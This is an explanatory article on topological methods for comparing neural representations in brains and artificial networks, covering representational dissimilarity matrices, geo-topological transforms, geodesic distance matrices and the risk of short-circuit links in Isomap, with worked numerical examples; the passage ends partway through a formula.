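# Topological comparison of neural representations in brains and artificial networks

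## Response patterns, distance matrices and connectedness

Topological comparison of neural representations is a family of methods for judging whether two systems, such as an area of visual cortex and a layer of an artificial neural network, organise the same stimuli in the same way. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers usually judge this by measuring how far apart the responses to different stimuli are. Topological methods start from the same distances but are used to study how the responses connect, that is, which ones are neighbours and whether chains of neighbours close into loops. They draw on topology, the branch of mathematics that studies the properties shapes keep when stretched or bent.

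### From responses to distances

When an animal looks at a picture, each recorded neuron responds with some level of activity, and the list of those levels is the picture's response pattern. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, each entry in the list is the response of a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. In an artificial network, each entry is the activation value of a unit in one layer. A list of n numbers is also a point in a space with n axes, so a set of stimuli becomes a cloud of points.

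Two such clouds have no axes in common. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) points out that a dimension of a language model's internal state has no counterpart in a second network, let alone in a recording from cortex. But both systems receive the same stimuli, so researchers compare the distances between one system's responses to those stimuli with the corresponding distances in the other.

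A toy case with two units shows how this goes. Suppose a picture of a cat evokes the pattern (1, 1), a dog (4, 1) and a car (4, 5). The Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, so the cat and the car lie √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. Doing this for every pair gives a table:

| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| car | 5 | 4 | 0 |

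This is the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM. It is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so three stimuli yield three distinct numbers, and N stimuli yield N(N − 1)/2. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) uses 92 images for its demonstration, which yield 4,186 distinct numbers.

Euclidean distance is one choice among several. Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, and it ignores differences in overall level and strength. For example, the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0, although their Euclidean distance is about 3.7. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for noise. The same picture evokes a slightly different pattern each time, so each point is the centre of a small cloud of responses. If the first unit's responses vary with a standard deviation of 1 and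 the second's vary independently with a standard deviation of 4, the difference in each unit's response is divided by that unit's standard deviation. This leaves the cat and the dog 3 apart but brings the dog and the car to within 1 of each other. The dog and the car, which had been further apart than the cat and the dog, are now the closest pair in the set. When the noise in different units is correlated, the calculation uses the whole noise covariance matrix Σ, and the distance between patterns a and b becomes √((a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b)).

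The purpose of this rescaling is to make distance measure how well an observer could tell two stimuli apart. Suppose two stimuli have Gaussian blurs with the same spread σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance d apart. An ideal observer guessing which stimulus caused a response needs only the response's position along the line joining the centres. Along that line the blurs are two bell curves of width σ, and the observer chooses the stimulus whose peak is nearer. The proportion of correct guesses is Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 69% at a distance of one σ, 84% at two and 93% at three. The proportion depends on the distance between the centres but not on the direction from one to the other, which would not be true if the noise were wider in some directions than in others.

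Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, state that under such noise, Euclidean distance rises with discriminability, whether discriminability is measured by an optimal decoder, a linear decoder or mutual information. If the noise is Gaussian but uneven, the same is true of the Mahalanobis distance. Both results assume that the noise does not depend on the stimulus, but neurons often violate this assumption because their variability tends to grow with their firing rate. Taking square roots of the responses largely corrects for this when the noise is independent and Poisson, but Kriegeskorte and Wei call the general case unresolved.

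Noise also inflates measured distances, because the errors are squared and cannot cancel, as Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) explain in *Representational models*. With 100 voxels and independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each, two stimuli that evoke the same true pattern will appear about 14 units apart. The usual remedy is to compute the difference between the two patterns separately in each half of the data and multiply the results, so that the noise averages to zero. Lin (2023) notes in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* that the bias does little harm when only the order of the distances matters. It matters much more for anyone testing whether two stimuli evoke the same response pattern.

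### Comparing two systems

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by comparing their RDMs for the same stimuli. The analyst lists the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. Suppose a network layer with 500 units places the cat and the dog 0.2 apart, the dog and the car 0.5, and the cat and the car 0.9. These distances have the same order as those in the table above, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1, even though the units and the number of axes differ. If the dog were further from the car than the cat was, two ranks would swap and the correlation would fall to 0.5. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because an fMRI signal may reflect the underlying neural distances nonlinearly, so a good model can be expected to predict the order of the distances but not their exact proportions.

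By design, the RDM shows how well the stimuli can be told apart but not which neurons carry that information. Rotating the whole cloud of points changes what every neuron responds to but leaves all the distances in the RDM unchanged. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) add that when the noise is equal in all directions, the RDM captures the information available to any linear readout.

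Two other measures are often used alongside RSA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing network layers. CKA compares matrices of inner products between patterns instead of distances. For centred response matrices X and Y, with one row per stimulus, linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), which does not change when either set of responses is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one cloud of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) showed that this mismatch is a proper distance between representations.

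These measures often disagree on the same data. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of their use in neuroscience, cites several examples. It also cites evidence that CKA drifts towards its maximum when there are few stimuli and many neurons, as is normal in neural recording. The choice of stimuli can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages against the known acoustic layout of the vowels. Trained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545 in correlation. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved that gap by 0.146 on average.

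Despite their disagreements, RSA and CKA both depend on the arrangement of the full set of points. In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) found that the two behaved very similarly on three tasks and attributed this to that shared dependence. Kornblith and colleagues observe that Euclidean distances depend mainly on the largest principal components, the directions in which the cloud spreads most. A comparison of all distances therefore mostly reflects large-scale layout.

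Researchers often draw that layout using multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places one dot per stimulus on a page so that the distances between dots match the RDM as closely as possible. The three stimuli above fit exactly, as a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Four stimuli that are all equally far apart form a tetrahedron, so any flat drawing must distort some of the distances. MDS can also compare brain regions or network layers, with one dot for each and the dissimilarity between their RDMs as the distance. In Nili and colleagues' simulated example, the distances in such a drawing correlated at 0.94 with the true ones. These drawings are useful for forming hypotheses but poorly suited to testing them.

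### Neighbours, manifolds and loops

Everything so far has concerned geometry, meaning the distances among response patterns. Topology concerns the properties that stay the same however those distances change, as long as nothing is torn or glued together. A straight piece of string and a coiled one have the same topology. Joining the ends changes the topology by making a loop, which bending cannot undo.

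Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the simplest neural case, in which two neurons respond to the orientation of a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes. Each neuron's activity rises and falls in a smooth wave as the grating turns. If the two waves are a quarter of a cycle out of step, the response pattern traces a circle and returns to its start after half a turn of the grating, when the stripes look the same again. A larger offset squeezes the circle into an ellipse. This changes many of the distances between response patterns, but the patterns still form a loop because the stimuli repeat in a cycle.

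The set of response patterns to a continuous range of stimuli is a neural manifold if every small piece of it resembles flat space, as a short stretch of a circle resembles a line. Some tuning curves violate this condition because two quite different orientations evoke the same pattern, so the path of responses crosses itself like a figure eight. Around the crossing, the set looks like an X, which cannot be stretched into a line. Kriegeskorte and Wei also show that adding one neuron can separate the two strands, so a crossing in a recording of few neurons may be absent from the full population's responses. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) treat whether a given population's responses form a manifold as an empirical question.

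An experiment yields a finite number of points, so we need a rule for connecting them. The simplest rule joins two stimuli if their distance falls below a threshold, which produces the neighbour graph. In the toy example, a threshold of 3.5 joins the cat to the dog and leaves the car unconnected, while a threshold of 4.5 also joins the car to the dog. For eight evenly spaced gratings on a circle of radius 1, adjacent gratings are 0.77 apart and the next nearest are 1.41 apart, so a threshold of 1 produces a ring of eight links. Squashing the circle to three quarters of its height reduces the distance between the top and bottom gratings from 2 to 1.5 but leaves the same eight links.

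If the ring is squashed to a quarter of its height, however, the graph no longer shows the loop correctly. The top and bottom gratings are now 0.5 apart, while some true neighbours are 0.71 apart, so any threshold high enough to connect all the neighbours also connects points across the middle. The ellipse is still a loop, but eight samples are too few to show it. With sixteen gratings, no two true neighbours are more than 0.39 apart, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves the middle open again. Statements about the topology of a brain region always depend on sampling and on a threshold in this way, even when software chooses the threshold.

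Bending can also make stimuli harder for the brain to tell apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei simulated 30 stimuli along a line in the response space of two neurons, then curved the line and finally folded it back on itself without changing its length. Each stimulus stayed exactly as easy to tell from its immediate neighbours. But the distances between remote stimuli shrank, and with noisy responses, stimuli on opposite sides of the fold could be confused. The connections along the line stayed the same throughout, so a summary based only on them would have missed this loss of information.

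### What connections can add

The neighbour graph and the other topological summaries of a set of response patterns are all computed, directly or indirectly, from the RDM, so they cannot contain information that the distances lack. Lin and Kriegeskorte describe topological descriptors as functions of geometrical ones that reduce the information. Two systems with identical RDMs therefore have identical neighbour graphs at every threshold, but very different RDMs can also produce the same graph.

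A topological summary can emphasise changes in connections that a comparison of all distances would obscure. For example, 40 stimuli might lie along a closed curve whose two sides nearly touch at the waist. Moving one stimulus at the waist by 3% of the curve's width could bring it within the threshold distance of the stimulus opposite. The move changes only 39 of the 780 distances, each by at most that amount, so the old and new RDMs correlate almost perfectly. But the neighbour graph gains a link between two stretches that were far apart along the curve, and one loop becomes two.

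Lin and Kriegeskorte give two reasons why such a reweighting might be worthwhile. First, the exact distances in a brain area may vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to its function, while stimuli that are neighbours in one person remain neighbours in another. Second, some theories predict only how the responses are connected. A theory that orientation forms a loop, for example, is compatible with infinitely many RDMs, so there is no single matrix to test it against.

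The review *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) also emphasises that topological methods are robust to certain nonlinear distortions. This seems a weaker argument against standard practice, because rank correlations between RDMs can be robust in the same way. Squaring every distance, for example, changes neither the rank correlation nor the sequence of neighbour graphs produced as the threshold rises.

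The reweighting can also discard informative differences. Lin and Kriegeskorte give the example of a visual area that represents horizontal and vertical gratings more precisely than oblique ones. Its responses form a loop, as do those of an area with no such preference, so the topology does not distinguish the two areas. Noise is also a concern, because a small random displacement at the waist of the curve adds the same link as a real displacement. It is therefore an empirical question whether the differences that topological methods amplify reflect what a brain area or network layer computes, or mostly noise and the choice of stimuli.

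## Compressing the smallest and largest distances

A neighbour graph treats a pair of stimuli just inside the threshold and a pair just outside it as opposites, however little separates them. In noisy data many such pairs would swap sides if someone repeated the experiment. Lin and Kriegeskorte soften the cut by using two thresholds, a lower one l and an upper one u, with a ramp between them. Their geo-topological transform replaces each distance d in the RDM with

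- 0, if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l), if l < d < u
- 1, if d ≥ u

With l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, the distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0, 0, 0.4, 1 and 1. The middle value is 0.4 because 0.5 lies 0.10 above l, and the ramp from l to u is 0.25 wide. The transformed table is the representational geo-topological matrix (RGTM), and topological RSA (tRSA) compares these matrices instead of RDMs. Lin and Kriegeskorte chose a straight ramp for simplicity and note that a smooth curve, such as a logistic function, could replace it.

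### What the two thresholds do

Varying l and u produces a family of matrices from a single RDM. Here are five settings applied to the same five distances, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | l | u | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RDM | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Example above | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly a hard threshold | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
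| Local extractor | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Global extractor | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Lin and Kriegeskorte draw the family as a triangle, with l on the horizontal axis and u on the vertical. The ordinary RDM is in the upper left corner, and they call the settings around it geometry-sensitive. The sloping side is the line l = u, which they exclude because the ramp has no width there and the formula would divide by zero. The topology-sensitive settings are just inside this line, and their matrices are almost binary. Swapping the zeros and ones in such a matrix gives a neighbour graph.

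Local extractors, at the lower left end of that sloping side, separate very close neighbours from all other pairs, while global extractors, at the upper right end, separate very distant pairs from the rest.

The distances in an RGTM do not always fit an arrangement of points, so Lin and Kriegeskorte's description of stimuli closer than l as sharing a location cannot be literally true of the whole matrix. Suppose three stimuli lie on a line, 0.35 apart, so that the outer two are 0.70 apart. The example's thresholds change both short distances to 0 and the long one to 1. The outer stimuli would then both share a location with the middle one while being at the maximum distance from each other, which is impossible. An RGTM is therefore a table of scores for pairs, and an MDS drawing based on it may have to distort those scores badly. Shortest-path matrices, which add up distances along chains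 of neighbours, would put all three stimuli at distance 0 from one another.

### Ranks instead of raw distances

Distances in different systems are rarely measured in the same units. In the earlier toy example, the distances ran from 3 to 5 in one system and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the other, so a threshold of 1 would join no pair in the first and every pair in the second. Lin and Kriegeskorte therefore define l and u as quantiles, so l = 0.40 sets the smallest 40% of each RDM's distances to 0.

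They also convert the distances to ranks before applying the ramp. For example, distances of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 40 become 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 when they are ranked and placed at the midpoints of five equal intervals between 0 and 1, so the 40 has no more influence than a 9 would. The open-source Python package rsatoolbox now offers both steps as standard functions for RSA, as its *Operations on RDMs* explains.

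Lin and Kriegeskorte's fMRI test used 62 images, which form 1,891 pairs. Thresholds of 0.40 and 0.65 set the distances for about 756 pairs to 0 and 662 to 1, and the other 473 fall between 0 and 1. Barring ties, these counts are the same for every person, brain region and network layer. All RGTMs contain the same values, arranged differently.

This makes three common ways of comparing the matrices equivalent. Let a and b be the lists of entries above the diagonal in two RGTMs. Each list has M entries, with mean m and sum of squares S, and a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. Then

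- the squared Euclidean distance is 2S − 2a·b
- the cosine similarity is a·b / S
- the Pearson correlation is (a·b − Mm²) / (S − Mm²)

Since M, m and S are the same for all the matrices, only a·b varies. The model with the largest a·b has the smallest Euclidean distance to the brain data and the highest cosine and correlation with it. For example, the lists (0, 0, 0.4, 1, 1) and (0, 0.4, 0, 1, 1) have a squared distance of 0.32, a cosine of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.84. Replacing the second list with (1, 0, 0.4, 0, 1) worsens all three, to 2.00, 0.54 and 0.01.

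Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that their choice of Euclidean distance did not affect which model won. The algebra supports this for matrices from individuals. In their identification tests, however, each candidate was an average of the RGTMs from several people or networks. When individuals disagree on an entry, averaging pulls it towards the middle, so averages for different regions can have different sums of squares. The winner could then, in principle, depend on which of the three measures is used.

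Quantiles also hide differences in overall discriminability. A region in which every image evokes a clearly distinct pattern and a region that barely separates the images would both have 40% of their pairs set to 0.

### The case for compression

The lower threshold mainly reduces the effect of measurement noise. In the earlier example of 100 noisy voxels, two stimuli with a true distance of 3 will appear about 14.5 apart, while two with identical true patterns will appear about 14.1 apart. Repeated measurements scatter by about 1, so this difference is hard to detect. True distances of 30 and 33 also differ by 3, but they will appear as about 33.2 and 35.9, with a scatter of about 1.4, so they are easier to tell apart. The order of the smallest distances therefore mostly reflects noise, and setting them all to 0 loses little information.

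Lin and Kriegeskorte also argue that differences among very small distances hardly matter because an observer cannot tell any of those pairs apart. This argument is less convincing because it depends on how discriminability is measured. For the ideal observer described earlier, accuracy rises fastest at the smallest distances. The first standard deviation of separation adds 19 percentage points, and the third adds only 9. Mutual information does start flat, because it grows with the square of the distance when the distance is small. The argument from measurement noise does not depend on the measure of discriminability, but it implies that l should shrink as recordings improve.

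Discriminability levels off at large distances. The ideal observer is right 99.9% of the time when two stimuli are six standard deviations apart, and doubling that distance adds about a tenth of a percentage point. Lin and Kriegeskorte add that a linear readout can usually separate randomly placed clusters in a high-dimensional space into any two groups. For example, a flat boundary can divide 62 points in 100 dimensions in any way, unless the points are specially aligned. The exact distances between remote clusters do not affect whether they can be separated.

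They compare the arrangement to a storage room, where related things have to go in the same place but unrelated things can go in any of many other places. They therefore hypothesize that large distances vary from one brain or trained network to another without affecting function. This could be wrong. If an area places faces further from buildings than from animals in everyone, the difference between those two large distances is a stable property of the area, and a low u would erase it.

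Quantiles also don't fit these arguments, which concern distances relative to the noise, because a quantile depends only on how the distances compare with each other. If all 62 images were at least six standard deviations apart, discriminability would have levelled off for every pair, yet l = 0.40 would still set 756 of the distances to 0. On the fMRI data, 0.40 and 0.65 were the most accurate thresholds for identifying brain regions, but many other settings did about as well, and compression brought no significant gain over the ordinary RDM.

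### A ring with uneven spacing

Lin and Kriegeskorte's example of a visual area with extra precision near horizontal and vertical is also an argument against compression, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. The eight evenly spaced gratings from the earlier example sit 45 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, so neighbours are 0.77 apart. If the four gaps next to the horizontal and vertical gratings widen to 50 degrees and the other four narrow to 40, neighbours are 0.85 apart near horizontal and vertical and 0.68 apart near the obliques. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, an ideal observer can tell neighbours apart 85% of the time near horizontal and vertical and 80% of the time near the obliques.

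The closest gratings that are not neighbours are 1.29 apart in the uneven ring and 1.41 apart in the even ring. If l = 0.9 and u = 1.2, both rings produce the same RGTM, with 0 for the eight neighbouring pairs and 1 for the other twenty. The transform has discarded a real feature of the code from among the smallest distances, where the argument from noise suggests that compression loses the least information.

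Thresholds of l = 0.5 and u = 1 would preserve the difference in spacing. Neighbouring pairs would score 0.69 and 0.37 in the uneven ring, and 0.53 throughout the even one. A researcher who wants to know whether orientation forms a ring at all may want to discard the spacing. But if two models differ only in how precisely they represent horizontal and vertical orientations, the first pair of thresholds would remove all the evidence for choosing between them.

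### Choosing l and u without fitting them to the result

Trying many thresholds and reporting only the best result makes false positives more likely. With ten independent settings, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring settings of l and u give similar matrices, so the actual increase is smaller, but not zero.

The analyst can avoid choosing thresholds if each theory predicts a graph. In that case, Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend computing the rank correlation between the predicted matrix and the untransformed brain RDM. If the models predict full geometries and the question concerns topology, Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest transforming only the brain RDM and comparing it with the untransformed model RDMs, which still requires choosing l and u.

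The choice of thresholds may follow from the theory being tested. A theory that eight orientations form a ring predicts links between 8 of the 28 pairs, or 29%, so the thresholds should lie close to that quantile. Lin and Kriegeskorte also allow thresholds taken from an earlier study with different data, or from a separate analysis of how well each setting identifies brain regions or network layers. Failing that, they suggest entering a few settings as separate models and correcting for the number of tests. In every case, they ask analysts to report any search for thresholds in full.

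### Searching over thresholds

A related method searches over many thresholds and accounts for this search in its significance test. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2018) introduced it in *Adaptive Geo-Topological Independence Criterion* as a general test of whether two variables are statistically dependent. Its name in Lin's thesis is the adaptive geo-topological dependence measure (AGTDM).

The method starts from distance correlation, an established measure that asks whether pairs of observations that are far apart in one variable also tend to be far apart in the other. Let (X, Y) be one observation, let (X′, Y′) be another drawn independently, and let Y″ be the second variable from a third. The distance covariance is

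E[|X − X′| |Y − Y′|] + E[|X − X′|] E[|Y − Y′|] − 2E[|X − X′| |Y − Y″|]

where E denotes the average over all such draws. Dividing by the square root of the product of the same quantity for X with itself and for Y with itself gives the distance correlation. AGTDM applies the geo-topological transform to all the distances first, repeats the calculation for many thresholds and keeps the highest score. The thresholds can differ between the two variables. With ten candidate levels, each variable has 45 possible ranges, so there are 2,025 combinations to try.

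The spiral example shows why the search can help. The two variables are the horizontal and vertical positions of points along a spiral. A vertical line crosses the spiral several times, so one horizontal position can match several heights, and a large horizontal distance between two points is a poor guide to the vertical distance. But points close together on the same arm are close in both directions. Ordinary distance correlation gave every distance its full weight and missed the relationship. The search detected it, and scored highest with a range of 0 to 0.1 for both variables, which treats all distances beyond a tenth of the maximum as equal.

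A search this broad will find a combination of thresholds that gives a misleadingly high score even in unrelated data. To correct for this, the test shuffles the pairing between the two variables, which destroys any real relationship, and repeats the whole search. It does this many times and records the best score each time. The original result is significant at the 5% level only if its best score exceeds 95% of the best scores from the shuffled data. Comparing it with shuffled scores at the winning thresholds alone would be too lenient, because those thresholds were optimized for the original data but not for the shuffled data.

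Lin and Kriegeskorte measured the test's power, the share of truly dependent datasets in which it found a significant relationship. These are the averages over a range of noise levels, with the plain correlation between the two distance matrices, as in ordinary RSA, in the last column:

| Pattern | Adaptive test | Distance correlation | Distance-matrix correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
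| Parabola | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Sine wave | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Circle | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Checkerboard | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Compared with the plain correlation, the search did almost as well on the linear pattern, much better on the sine wave and the checkerboard, and slightly worse on the circle.

Lin and Kriegeskorte support the test with a theorem showing that, given unlimited data, the transformed measures equal zero if the variables are independent. Their summary also claims the converse, that a value of zero implies independence, but the theorem does not cover it. The standard argument for the converse requires the square roots of the transformed distances to be possible distances between points, and the three stimuli on a line show that this fails when l is above 0. Taking the maximum over all thresholds avoids the problem because the search includes the untransformed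 distances, so the maximum must be above zero whenever the ordinary distance correlation is.

A larger limitation for comparing models with brains is that AGTDM tests only whether some relationship exists. Many layers of a vision network will have some relationship to a visual area, so a significant result does little to distinguish one layer from the others. Two layers may also reach their highest scores at different thresholds, and those scores then measure agreement over different ranges of distance. To rank models, an analyst still needs to use the same thresholds for all of them.

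## Shortest paths and self-intersections

The geo-topological transform changes each distance separately, so apart from the ranking, a pair's score in the RGTM does not depend on other stimuli. Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose a matrix whose scores do depend on other stimuli, the representational geodesic-distance matrix (RGDM). A geodesic is the shortest path between two points that stays within a given set. For example, the shortest route over the Earth's surface between two cities is longer than a straight tunnel between them. The RGDM estimates such paths through a set of response patterns using only steps between neighbouring patterns.

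### Building the matrix

The calculation starts from the RDM and the two thresholds l and u:

1. Link every pair of stimuli whose distance is below u.
2. Weight each link by its transformed distance.
3. For every pair of stimuli, find the chain of links with the smallest total weight.
4. Enter that total in the table, or infinity if no chain joins the pair.

With l = 0.40 and u = 0.65, two stimuli 0.9 apart have no direct link. If a third stimulus lies 0.5 from one and 0.6 from the other, the path through it has length 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. In the RGTM, the same pair has a value of 1 with or without the third stimulus.

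Lin and Kriegeskorte find the shortest chains using Dijkstra's algorithm. It starts at one stimulus and keeps a provisional path length for each of the others, initially infinite. At each step it takes the unfinished stimulus with the smallest provisional length, makes that length final, and checks whether going through this stimulus shortens the route to any of its neighbours. A final length cannot improve later, because every remaining route is at least as long and no link has a negative weight. Running the algorithm from each stimulus fills the table.

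This way of estimating distance comes from Isomap, a method for drawing low-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. Their standard example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, where two points on adjacent turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The straight-line distance between near neighbours approximates their distance along the sheet, so adding up many short hops approximates the longer distances. Isomap then applies multidimensional scaling to the path lengths to unroll the sheet. Lin and Kriegeskorte instead compare the tables of path lengths from different systems.

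Isomap adds up distances along a path, while Lin and Kriegeskorte first rank the distances and then transform them, so an RGDM entry is a sum of transformed ranks. A lower threshold l above 0 also reduces the weight of every link. For example, with l = 0.4, a chain of four links of 0.5 and a chain of two links of 1.0 both cover a distance of 2. Before division by u − l, the first has a weight of 4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.4 and the second 2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 1.2. Shortest paths will therefore tend to pass through regions where the experimenter happened to include many similar stimuli. An RGDM is proportional to Isomap's estimate only if l is 0 and the analyst skips the ranking.

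With those two choices, raising u to the maximum turns the RGDM back into the RDM, up to scale, because every pair then has a direct link and no detour is shorter than that link. This result depends on the distance measure, since correlation distance allows detours that are shorter than the direct link. For example, three centred patterns at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees have correlation distances of 0.5 between neighbours and 1.5 between the outer two, so the route through the middle pattern has a length of 1.

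The RGDM can also reverse the order of two distances, which the RGTM never does. Capel's lecture slides, *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, illustrate this with three points on a bent curve, where A is nearer to C than to B in a straight line but nearer to B along the curve. Because of such reversals, the RGDM provides information that rank correlations between RDMs do not.

### A worked example with twelve stimuli

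Suppose twelve stimuli, numbered 0 to 11, lie on a closed curve shaped like a peanut, with neighbours 1 apart. Stimuli 0 and 6 face each other across the waist, 1.2 apart, and all other non-neighbours are at least that far apart. With l = 0 and u = 1.1, only neighbours have links. The transform would also divide every length by 1.1, but this example omits that step because it doesn't affect the argument. The shortest path from 0 to 6 goes halfway round the curve and has length 6.

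Now pinch the waist until 0 and 6 are 0.2 apart, and let the two lobes slide slightly inwards so that neighbours stay 1 apart. This adds a single link. Starting from stimulus 1, Dijkstra's algorithm now reaches stimulus 5 by way of 0 and 6, with a length of 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2. The old route through 2, 3 and 4 has a length of 4. These are the path lengths from stimulus 1 to all the others:

| To stimulus | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
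|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| After | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The new link shortens 19 of the 66 shortest paths, and the average length of all 66 falls from 3.27 to 2.51. For one layout of these points in a plane, the correlation between the matrices before and after the pinch is 0.99 for the RDMs but 0.57 for the RGDMs.

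All 19 shorter paths depend on one measured distance, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence that something has changed. If the 0.2 is an error, all 19 path lengths are wrong. An analysis that treats the entries of an RGDM as independent observations will therefore underestimate the uncertainty.

The RGDM also has a weakness that the RGTM does not share, which is that a small change in one distance can shorten many paths at once. Suppose the gap in the example narrows only from 1.11 to 1.09. In the RGTM, the score for stimuli 0 and 6 drops from 1 to 0.99. In the RGDM, a new link appears between them, the length of their path falls from 6 to 1.09, and the same 19 paths get shorter. The ramp makes a link's weight change gradually, but the link still appears all at once, so the RGDM still has the hard cut that Lin and Kriegeskorte designed the transform to avoid.

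### Four constructed shapes

Lin and Kriegeskorte use four shapes to demonstrate the effect of a crossing, each sampled at 40 points that stand for stimuli. The "flat 8" is a figure eight lying in a plane, and the "bent 8" is the same figure curved through a third dimension. The other two shapes are "untangled" versions of these, in which a small displacement separates the two strands at the crossing, leaving one hole instead of two.

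They then computed an RDM, an RGTM and an RGDM for each shape, with l = 0 and u = 0.075, and used multidimensional scaling to see which shapes each kind of matrix grouped together. The RDMs grouped the two flat shapes together and the two bent shapes together, because bending changes the distances between many remote points, while untangling barely moves the points. The RGTMs reflected both differences. With u this low, almost every pair has a value of 1, so the few pairs that become neighbours at the crossing stand out as two small patches in the matrix.

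The RGDMs mainly separated shapes that cross themselves from those that do not. Where a curve crosses itself, a path can switch strands instead of following the whole curve, which shortens the paths between many pairs of points, as in the twelve-stimulus example. Bending a curve does not change distances along it, so it has little effect unless it brings remote parts within u of each other.

If the 0.075 is a quantile, as in the rest of their analyses, about 58 of the 780 pairs are linked. A closed loop of 40 stimuli needs 40 links, which leaves about 18 for other close pairs. The total would be the same for all four shapes, so any links gained at the crossing would have to replace links elsewhere on the curve.

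Lin and Kriegeskorte constructed these shapes rather than measuring them in a brain or a network. They used noise-free points and thresholds that reveal a crossing they had built in. The demonstration shows that an RGDM can be highly sensitive to a self-intersection, but it provides no evidence that any visual area has one or that an analyst could find one in real recordings.

### Short circuits

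The main danger in real recordings is a false link between points that are not true neighbours. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) raised this objection in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, soon after Isomap appeared. They noted that researchers had already used shortest paths to flatten maps of the folded cortex, but had to check by hand that points on opposite banks of a fold did not count as neighbours, a check that Isomap lacks. Balasubramanian and Schwartz then added noise to the Swiss roll of 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of 2% of the roll's smallest dimension. A link threshold of 5, which had worked on the clean data, now joined adjacent turns of the roll, and the resulting map had gross folds. They called these false links short circuits and noted that even one can alter many entries in the table of path lengths.

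In their published reply, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford showed that a slightly lower threshold, between 4.3 and 4.6, gave a correct map of the same noisy data. They also described how to find such a threshold without knowing the shape in advance. For each candidate value, the analyst checks how many points are left out of the largest connected piece and how badly a flat map fits the path lengths. On the noisy data, a threshold of 5 left 25% of the variance in path lengths unexplained, while thresholds between 4.3 and 4.6 left 1% or less. With 1,000 points, the method worked as long as the standard deviation of the noise stayed below about 12% of the gap between turns. With 2,000 points, the limit rose to as much as 20%.

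The twelve-stimulus example shows why more points help. Before the pinch, any u between 1 and 1.2 gives the correct links. If noise can move each response pattern by up to c, neighbours may appear as much as 1 + 2c apart, and the stimuli across the waist may appear as little as 1.2 − 2c apart. The range of safe thresholds shrinks from both ends and vanishes when c reaches 0.05. With 24 stimuli on the same curve, neighbours are 0.5 apart, and the range does not vanish until c reaches 0.175. Experiments with 40 or 62 stimuli have far less room for error than a Swiss roll with 1,000 points, unless the responses form a very simple shape.

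The reply to Balasubramanian and Schwartz defends Isomap well, but its argument does not apply to the search for self-intersections. The fit of a flat map is a useful guide only if the data come from a sheet that can lie flat. A figure eight that truly crosses itself would fit a straight line badly at every threshold, so the analyst cannot use a poor fit to decide whether a link across the waist is false.

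The mathematics behind Isomap has the same limitation. Tenenbaum and colleagues proved that, with enough points, every path length d_G through the graph is close to the true distance d_M along the manifold:

(1 − λ₁) d_M ≤ d_G ≤ (1 + λ₂) d_M

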